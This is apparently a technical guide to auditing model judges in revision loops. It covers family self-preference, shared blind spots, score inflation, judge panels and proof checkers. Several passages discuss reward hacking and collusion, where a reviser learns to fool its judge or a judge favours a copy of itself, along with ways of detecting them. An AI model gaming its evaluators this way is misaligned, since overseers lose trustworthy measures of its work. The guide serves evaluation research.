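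A placebo arm sometimes provides evidence against a problem. Zhang and Yang ran a six-round loop with no shared history and compared it with generic revision. The judge's feedback added only 0.06 points (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.30). With 20 pairs, the study could have missed a small effect, but it suggests that a few rounds in fresh conversations don't always make a reviser cater to its judge.

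### Step 7: Have people rate the drafts

Each rater should see only one version of any draft, without knowing its round, its author or the judge's score. Someone who sees two versions can often guess which came later and may expect it to be better. The essay experiment used the same precaution. The experiment should assign versions at random and include the first draft, the last and at least one from the middle.

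The judge's residual for each draft is its score minus the average human score. If the residual grows from round to round, the judge's scores are rising relative to the human raters' scores.

Residuals can also show family preference. Jiang and colleagues had three people and two model judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rate 180 short stories by twelve models. On a 20-point scale, GPT's residual was 0.52 points higher for stories by its two relatives than for those by other families (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.67), and 0.45 points higher for its own stories. DeepSeek showed no clear self-preference. On longer stories, neither judge showed clear self-preference, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule it out.

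The preference was too small to change the ranking of the models. It might reflect something good about GPT's stories that the human raters undervalued. Comparing the two judges' residuals on the same stories would test that, since a quality the raters undervalued should raise both residuals.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What to do | Prediction | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
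| Real improvement | Compare the score with hidden checks and human ratings | All three rise, and by more than with a placebo | The hidden checks leaked, or cover too little |
| Shared blind spot | Have the judge do the task alone | False acceptances concentrate on tasks the judge fails | Those tasks may be hard for every model |
| Familiarity | Have a third model reword the drafts | Extra leniency towards the judge's own family shrinks | Rewording may remove the fault or make it more obvious |
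| Context effect | Have the judge mark the same draft in a fresh conversation | Leniency shrinks | The new conversation may lack information the judge needs |
| Reward hacking | Measure every round | The gap between the score and the outside measure grows | Unnoticed defects can also build up |
| Collusion | Change the stakes and keep the text the same | Verdicts change with the stakes, mainly for a copy of the judge | The judge may take the wording as a hint |

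Reward hacking is the hardest to isolate, because a reviser that keeps adding faults the judge can't detect will also widen the gap. It helps to run a version of Zhou's check in which the same judge grades faulty drafts from early and late rounds in new conversations. If it passes more of the late drafts, people should read them to see whether the reviser found a way to fool the judge or just made subtler mistakes.

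The reworded drafts need to go through the outside measure again, so that the comparison includes only those that still have their fault. Leniency may have several causes at once. If it falls by half after rewording, something other than surface familiarity probably accounts for the rest.

### A worked audit

The numbers in this example are invented. Models A and B each supply 500 drafts that failed the outside measure, and both judges mark all 1,000. These are the shares they accept:

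| Judge | A's faulty drafts | B's faulty drafts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 36% | 24% |
| B | 22% | 30% |

Judge A accepts 14 percentage points more of A's faulty drafts than judge B does. Judge B accepts 6 points more of B's. Together, these give the interaction:

(36 − 22) + (30 − 24) = 20 points.

This is the sum of the two families' extra leniency, so the average is 10 points per family. If the four cells are independent, the standard error is

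√[(0.36×0.64 + 0.22×0.78 + 0.30×0.70 + 0.24×0.76) / 500] ≈ 0.040,

or about 4 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 28, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The interval would be wider if many drafts came from the same tasks. If the 500 drafts were five attempts at each of 100 tasks, and the judge always gave all five the same verdict, each cell would have only 100 independent results. The standard error would be about 9 points, and the interval would run from about 2 to 38.

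The interaction could still come from favouritism or from shared blind spots. The judges' own attempts at the tasks help to tell these apart. Suppose judge A failed 150 of the 500 tasks behind A's drafts when it worked alone:

| Tasks | A's faulty drafts | Accepted by judge A | Accepted by judge B | Extra acceptances by A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A fails alone | 150 | 105 | 50 | 55 |
| Judge A solves alone | 350 | 75 | 60 | 15 |
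| Total | 500 | 180 | 110 | 70 |

Of judge A's 70 extra acceptances, 55 are on tasks it can't do itself. This suggests that most of the difference comes from shared blind spots, and that rewording the drafts would remove little of it. Favouritism could still contribute on those 150 tasks, since a judge that is unsure of the answer may rely more on style.

The experiment then compares the live loops in which model A revises its own drafts. Inflation is the rise in the judge's pass rate minus the rise in the share of drafts that pass the outside measure.

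| Judge in the loop | Rise in the judge's pass rate | Rise in the outside measure | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 points | 8 points | 24 points |
| B | 20 points | 15 points | 5 points |

On the outside measure, the drafts improved nearly twice as much with judge B as with judge A, but anyone who looked only at the judges' scores would choose judge A.

This doesn't prove that sharing a family caused the inflation, because judge B may be better at the task or give clearer feedback. The loops on B's drafts would help test this, since a judge that is better in general should also do better there. If judge A instead produced less inflation than judge B on those drafts, that would be stronger evidence of a family effect, though the cause could still be blind spots, favouritism or both.

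Inflation also measures only the change in the judge's error, not its size. Suppose 50% of the first drafts were good and judge A passed only 26%. After revision, 58% were good and it passed 58%. Inflation would still be 24 points, although the judge had only stopped being too strict. An audit report should therefore include the starting and final rates and the false acceptances in each round.

A constant bonus can't cause inflation, as *Rubric Dropout* also notes, but a fixed preference for lists can if the reviser adds more lists each round.

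*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "reward hacking" only when the judge's bias grows while true quality stays flat or falls. Quality rose in both loops, so neither would count under this definition, even though three-quarters of the gain with judge A was inflation.

A placebo loop can show how much of the inflation comes from wording. If it raised judge A's pass rate by 10 points and left the outside measure unchanged, rewording alone could account for about 10 of the 24 points. Some of the inflation may also be due to chance. If the difference between the judge's change and the outside measure's change has a standard deviation of 0.7 per draft, 200 drafts give a standard error of about 5 points, so the 5-point inflation with judge B would be indistinguishable from zero.

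### What can go wrong

**Unequal ability** can create an interaction without favouritism. Suppose judge A's odds of accepting any faulty draft are three times judge B's, and both judges' odds of accepting a faulty draft are three times as high when A wrote it. If judge B accepts 10% of B's faulty drafts, it will accept 25% of A's, while judge A will accept 25% of B's and 50% of A's. The interaction is (50 − 25) + (10 − 25) = 10 percentage points, although neither judge treats its own family differently.

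Calculating the interaction in odds avoids this problem. In the worked audit, judge A's odds of accepting A's drafts are 2.0 times judge B's, and judge B's odds of accepting B's drafts are 1.4 times judge A's. The product of these ratios is 2.7, where 1 would mean no interaction. The 95% confidence interval is about 1.8 to 4.0, so the conclusion holds.

Judges may also differ in strictness. To compare how many real changes each judge noticed, Chen and colleagues asked for graded scores and set each judge's pass mark themselves, so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of the placebos. A judge that shows little favouritism can still miss most errors. In *EngTrace*, leaving out the judge from a model's own family hardly changed that model's score, yet each judge accepted 90% to 97% of the incorrect steps it saw from most models.

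**Reusing the same tasks** makes results look better than they are. If a team changes the rubric or instructions after each run, it will gradually fit them to those tasks. It should keep a separate set of tasks for one final test and write down its predictions and planned analysis before seeing any results. Zhang and Yang did this at each of six stages, and their records include the tests that failed.

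**Checks can become targets** even if neither model sees them. When a team uses the hidden checks to choose between versions of a loop, it selects versions that happen to do well on those checks. *SpecBench* gives an example with visible tests. A search method that always kept the program with the best visible score produced the largest gap between visible and hidden results when used with the Codex agent. Hidden checks need replacing once they have influenced a decision, and the reviser's tools must not have access to the files that contain them.

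**Weak agreement among human raters** makes the estimate of improvement less precise, but random disagreement doesn't inflate it when the raters don't know which round a text comes from. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.45, averaging three raters' scores gives a reliability of about 0.71, where 1 would be perfect, and averaging ten gives about 0.89.

More raters won't help if people want different things. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that, for emotional support and similar conversations, agreement remained low even with 100 ratings per item and varied with the raters' identity and culture. In such cases, reporting each group's ratings separately is more informative. Another option is to drop criteria on which people can't agree. Chen and colleagues set a minimum agreement of 75% in advance and excluded two types of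 edit that fell below it.

A team that replaces some human raters with models should test the models on a sample that people have also rated. The fair benchmark for a model's agreement with people is how well people agree with one another. On HealthBench's medical criteria, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 for agreement with doctors, while the doctors averaged 0.65 with each other.

### When a task has no clear truth

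For some tasks, such as comforting someone, no program or record can show which answer is better. Huang and colleagues propose three substitutes for a human standard. Judges from different families should agree on the ranking of the models, the finding should hold with judges that had no part in designing the test, and the test should reproduce a known difference between older and newer models.

All three can succeed while the judges share the same mistaken preferences. In this study, the combined ranking from five judge families was very consistent, but its correlation with ratings from people in real support conversations was only about 0.40, or 0.15 using a method that handles tied ratings better. Many of the human ratings were close to the maximum, which may partly explain the weak correlation.

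Rewriting the rubric around things a judge can count reduced disagreement among strong judges by 85%. It hardly changed the verdicts of a much weaker model, Qwen2.5 7B, so some failures need a better judge rather than a better rubric. Countable criteria may also be easier for a reviser to exploit, and agreement on them doesn't show that they capture what matters.

Experimenters can still plant defects in replies to such tasks. Huang and colleagues built artificial models with known behaviours and predicted how the rubric should rank them, and 13 of 16 predictions were correct. One could do the same with single replies. For example, if a person says they only want someone to listen, adding three paragraphs of advice makes a reply worse. A judge that misses this shouldn't guide revisions of such replies, even if nobody can say what the best reply would be.

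## Choose a judge, a panel or an outside check

A team that finds a weakness in its judge can replace it with anything from a fresh copy of the same model to a human expert. These options remove different errors, so a more expensive one isn't always better.

| Option | What it removes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, fresh conversation | Leniency that comes from a shared conversation | Errors and preferences in the weights | Almost none |
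| Another model from the same family | Some errors particular to one model | Many shared errors, and often family preference | Often lower accuracy |
| A model from another family | Some family preference and some error correlation | Errors common to most models | A second supplier, and a test of the new judge's accuracy |
| A panel of models | Random variation and individual quirks | Errors that most of the judges share | One call per judge |
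| A program | Reliance on a model's opinion about whatever it tests | Everything the tests leave out | Writing good tests |
| A proof checker | Invalid steps in an argument | Mistakes in translating the task into formal language | Translation and the search for a proof |
| A person | Many errors particular to models | Inattention, and differences in taste | Time and money |

### A different model as an addition

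In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song compared a fresh copy of the same model with other kinds of reviewers on 30 pieces of work containing 150 planted errors. A strong but different model scored about as well as the fresh copy, and a cheaper different model scored no higher.

The strong different model and the fresh copy found partly different errors, and only 41% of the errors found by at least one of them were found by both. One review by each found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by fresh copies. But the mixed pair was not clearly better than two reviews by the strong model, so the improvement may come from that model's ability rather than its independence. For a team that already has a decent judge, adding a second model looks safer than replacing the judge with it.

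### How much a judge improves the answers

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge adds to a system that keeps generating answers until the judge accepts one. They tested 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. Three were synthetic (logic problems, Sudoku and matrix multiplication), two were mathematics tests, and four covered common sense, science and other subject knowledge.

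Their measure, verifier gain, is the judge's precision minus the solver's accuracy. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. With *q* for the solver's accuracy and, as in the earlier pass-rate formula, *t* and *f* for the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge passes,

gain = *q*·*t* / (*q*·*t* + (1 − *q*)·*f*) − *q*.

Suppose the solver is right 60% of the time, and the judge passes 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 54 right ones and 20 wrong ones. Its precision is 54/74, or 73%, a gain of 13 points over the solver's 60%. The table adds a stricter judge, then pairs that judge with a better solver.

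| Solver's accuracy | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Precision | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 50% | 73.0% | 13.0 points |
| 60% | 90% | 30% | 81.8% | 21.8 points |
| 85% | 90% | 30% | 94.4% | 9.4 points |

The formula gives an upper limit, because it pools attempts at easy and hard problems. If a solver always gets the same half of the problems right and the rest wrong, trying again can't help, yet the formula would still predict a gain of 25 points with the stricter judge. Lu and colleagues compared predicted and actual gains for 144 pairs of solver and judge. The predictions were more accurate when the solver could make up to ten attempts than when it could make only three. Verifier gain is therefore more useful for ranking judges than for forecasting how much one will help.

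The main comparison used 21 models that had gone through post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason. Checking helped most when the judge and solver came from different families, less when they came from the same family, and least when a model checked itself. Models that were better at solving the problems gained no more than weaker ones from checking their own answers. The better solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their relatives, and slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Judges also accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own.

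One reason for the small gains from self-checking may be that strong models already check their work as they solve a problem. The team searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". These phrases appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Keywords are a crude measure of checking, but the explanation is plausible because an error that survives a model's first check is likely to survive a second check by the same model.

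Gains were also larger for logic, Sudoku and mathematics than for factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. But a short program can check a Sudoku grid perfectly, so some of the tasks where model judges helped most don't need one.

### Why two studies seem to disagree about families

These results seem to conflict with those of Gorbett and colleagues, who found that pairing models from different families barely reduced joint errors. But Gorbett and colleagues had two models separately assess the same fixed claims, and measured how often both accepted a false one. The results above measure verifier gain when a judge reads a solution that another model generated. A related judge may find a solution's reasoning persuasive because it is familiar, and only a study in which the judge reads solutions could detect that.

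The choice of measure explains little by itself. Suppose a solver is wrong 20% of the time, the judge passes 90% of right answers, and joint errors fall from 9.8% to 8.9%, as they did in the fixed-claims study. Precision then rises from 88.0% to 89.0%, a gain about as small as the fall in joint errors.

The solvers' accuracy probably explains more. Lu and colleagues kept the judge the same and changed whose work it marked. When a strong model judges other families, many of the solvers are weaker than the judge, which leaves more room for improvement. In the table above, the stricter judge treats both solvers the same way but adds 21.8 points to the weaker one and 9.4 to the better one. Weak solvers' mistakes may also be easier to spot.

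The two studies also define families differently. Gorbett and colleagues put all Qwen models in one family. Lu and colleagues count the base version of a model, before post-training, as belonging to a different family from the post-trained version. The main comparison leaves out base models, but it still treats Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families and counts four DeepSeek models as another, though these are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further. Of the 324 "cross-family" pairings, 188 (58%) are therefore between models with Qwen ancestry. If the larger gains appear even between these relatives, distant ancestry can't be the whole cause.

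The findings are therefore compatible. There is good evidence against relying on a strong model to check itself, but weaker evidence that a judge from another family does better than an equally accurate one from the same family.

Researchers could settle the question by having related and unrelated judges mark the same right and wrong solutions from several model families. The judges would need to be equally good at solving the problems alone. Each would mark every solution with the reasoning shown, then mark only the final answer in a new conversation, so that the study could report both verifier gain and joint errors. If the unrelated judges did better only when they saw the reasoning, familiar arguments would be the likely cause. If they did no better either way, the differences in Lu and colleagues' study probably came from the models' abilities.

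### How many independent votes a panel contains

A panel averages the verdicts of several judges, which helps only to the extent that their errors differ. The variance formula given earlier for repeated checks also applies here: averaging *n* judges with an error correlation of ρ reduces the variance to (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n* of a single judge's. It comes from adding *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each ρ times as large, and dividing by *n*². Averaging *m* independent judges would reduce the variance to 1/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes:

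*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so they provided 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Five such judges would provide 1.95. At that correlation, a panel of any size would provide fewer than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, effective votes.

The limit exists because each judge's error is partly shared with the other judges and partly its own. Voting partly cancels the individual errors but leaves the shared part. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, except for one unstable method that helped on one dataset and made results worse on another.

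Choosing one judge per family didn't help either. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families had 1.93 effective votes, and the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60.

### When a panel is worth the money

Kohli's panel was 0.2 points more accurate than its best member on one dataset about how sentences relate, but 6.5 and 2.5 points less accurate on two others. Weaker judges that made the same mistakes outvoted the accurate one. A team can avoid this by using only the best judge, but it needs labelled examples to identify that judge.

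Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, had better results with a panel of 21 judges. They gave seven models from different families three sets of instructions each. The judges decided whether a product description supported a claim about the product, such as its colour. Error correlations averaged 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between families. Of the 210 pairs, 21 were within a family and 189 across families, so the overall average was

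(21 × 0.53 + 189 × 0.34) / 210 = 0.36.

That gives about 2.6 effective votes. The same formula can be applied to smaller panels:

| Panel | Judges | Effective votes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family, three sets of instructions | 3 | 1.5 | 89.9% |
| Three families, one set | 3 | 1.8 | 91.8% |
| Seven families, one set | 7 | 2.3 | 93.2% |
| Seven families, three sets | 21 | 2.6 | 95.2% |

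Three judges from different model families did better than three from one family with different instructions. The full panel also beat the best single judge, which scored 92.1%. The panel cost about 2.3 cents per product.

The panel's lead is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the panel helped create the answer key. For 89% of products, the panel agreed with the label assigned when the description was generated, and the team accepted that label without review. An expert who audited 400 of these labels found 12 wrong. Counting such errors would reduce the panel's accuracy to about 93%. The best single judge's score would fall by no more than the panel's, and might rise.

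The panel also made errors that extra votes couldn't fix. For example, it marked as correct a claim that a wall clock had no alarm. The claim should have been marked "unknown" because the clock's description didn't mention an alarm.

Giving each model family one vote stops a large family from dominating, but can give weak families too much influence. Bugaud (2026) tested this in *Hidden Clones* with 17 models that answer questions about images. On one benchmark, the best model was right but the majority was wrong on 2.5% of questions. Family voting got 26% of these right, but it lost 1.5 points on a group of easier questions that made up 48% of the benchmark, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. A version that gave stronger families more weight gained 0.5 points on this benchmark and lost 0.6 on another.

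Strictness also matters when choosing a panel. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of how well models detect false citations, found that strict judges tended to agree with each other, as did lenient ones. A panel of only lenient judges adds little independent evidence, even if they come from different companies. A model's strictness can depend on the task. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), GPT-5.4 was strict about coding but more lenient about research reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 was the reverse.

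Panels have a clearer advantage over a model that judges itself. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of models from other families generally chose better answers across seven benchmarks than DeepSeek-V3.2 did when choosing from its own candidates. The panel used more models and was also independent, so the comparison can't show which difference helped.

Requiring two judges to accept the work can help even if their verdicts are correlated. If the stricter judge from the earlier table is paired with another like it, and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.36 on both right and wrong answers, together they pass 17% of wrong answers instead of 30%. They also pass 84% of right answers instead of 90%, so more good work goes back for revision. With a 60% accurate solver, precision rises from 82% to 88%. Two independent judges would reach 93%.

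### What a proof checker adds

In mathematics, a program called a proof checker can confirm that each step of an argument follows from the last. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, used one called Lean in training. The reviser writes eight answers to a problem, and the most common one goes through three steps:

1. A model translates the problem and the answer into a formal statement.
2. Another model call checks that the translation is faithful.
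3. A model searches for a proof, and Lean checks it.

If Lean accepts a proof, answers that match the proved one earn a reward. If it doesn't, the method slightly penalises the most common answer and spreads a small reward among the others. A failed search shows only that the system couldn't prove the answer, which may still be correct.

The team compared this process with a Qwen2.5-72B judge on the training problems:

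| Check | Accepted answers that were right (precision) | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Lean process | 84.5% | 88.0% |
| Model judge | 75.9% | 96.1% |

When both checked the same answers, the Lean process had 8.6 points more verifier gain. It was also slower, in the worst case adding about 200 seconds to each training step, compared with 80 for the model judge, although stored results reduced the delay as training went on. It accepted only about 30% of right answers with a single attempt at a proof, and 88% with up to sixteen attempts.

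Of the answers that passed the formal check, 15.5% were wrong. The team attributes these errors mainly to the translation into Lean. If a problem asks for the smallest *positive* solution and the translation leaves out "positive", Lean may correctly verify a proof about a different problem. A model decides whether the translation is faithful, so the process still depends on a model judge at its weakest step.

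The better signal alone was also not enough to improve training. The full method beat training on the model judge's scores by 1.0 to 2.3 points on average across three revisers, and roughly matched training on the true answers. Without the special reward for failed proofs, it did slightly worse than training on the judge's scores for two of the three revisers. A precise check that often gives no answer therefore needs a sensible rule for handling those cases.

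### Where other programs go wrong

Ordinary programs used as checks have similar gaps, as the visible tests in *SpecBench* showed. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that incomplete tests also rewarded wrong programs during training in all three model families it studied.

A program can also reject good work repeatedly. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's mistakes within groups of eight answers to the same mathematics problem, so the eight results carried only as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was highest for answers that are hard to parse, such as fractions and square roots. If a checker misreads one correct fraction, it will probably misread the next, and asking the reviser to try again won't help.

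No program can test some requirements, such as whether a brief chose the evidence a reader most needs.

### A guide by task and stakes

How much checking is worthwhile depends on the cost of an undetected fault. Suppose the stricter judge accepts 660 of 1,000 drafts, of which 120 are faulty, and a person can check a draft for $10. Checking all 660 costs $6,600, or $55 per fault if the person finds them all, so it is worthwhile if an undetected fault would cost more than $55. The two-judge rule leaves fewer faults, 66 in about 572 accepted drafts, so finding each one costs more, about $87.

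| Task | When a mistake is cheap to fix | When a mistake is costly |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Run tests, and use a model judge for readability | Add hidden tests, and have a person review security and anything the tests omit |
| Mathematics with a final answer | Have the judge solve the problem before it sees the answer | Use a proof checker, and have a person read the formal statement |
| Factual briefs | Use a program to check quotations and dates, and give the judge current sources | Have a person open the sources for every important claim |
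| Essays and advice | Use a judge in a fresh conversation, and stop after a few rounds | Have people rate several versions without knowing their order |
| Training a reviser | Use a fixed, accurate judge, and mix in problems with known answers | Also test regularly with checks that the training never uses |

For tasks that only a model or a person can judge, the best basis for choosing between models is how accurately they judge the team's own drafts. If two models are equally accurate, the team can choose the one from a different family than the reviser. A panel is worth using if it beats the best single judge on labelled examples, and one model from each of three families is a sensible starting point.

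A panel can also help decide which verdicts people should review. In *SynthAVE*, the label with the most votes was right for 98.8% of products when more than 85% of the judges chose it, but for only 65.1% when fewer than half did. A person should therefore review divided votes first, but also check a random sample of unanimous verdicts, because an error that every judge shares produces no disagreement.
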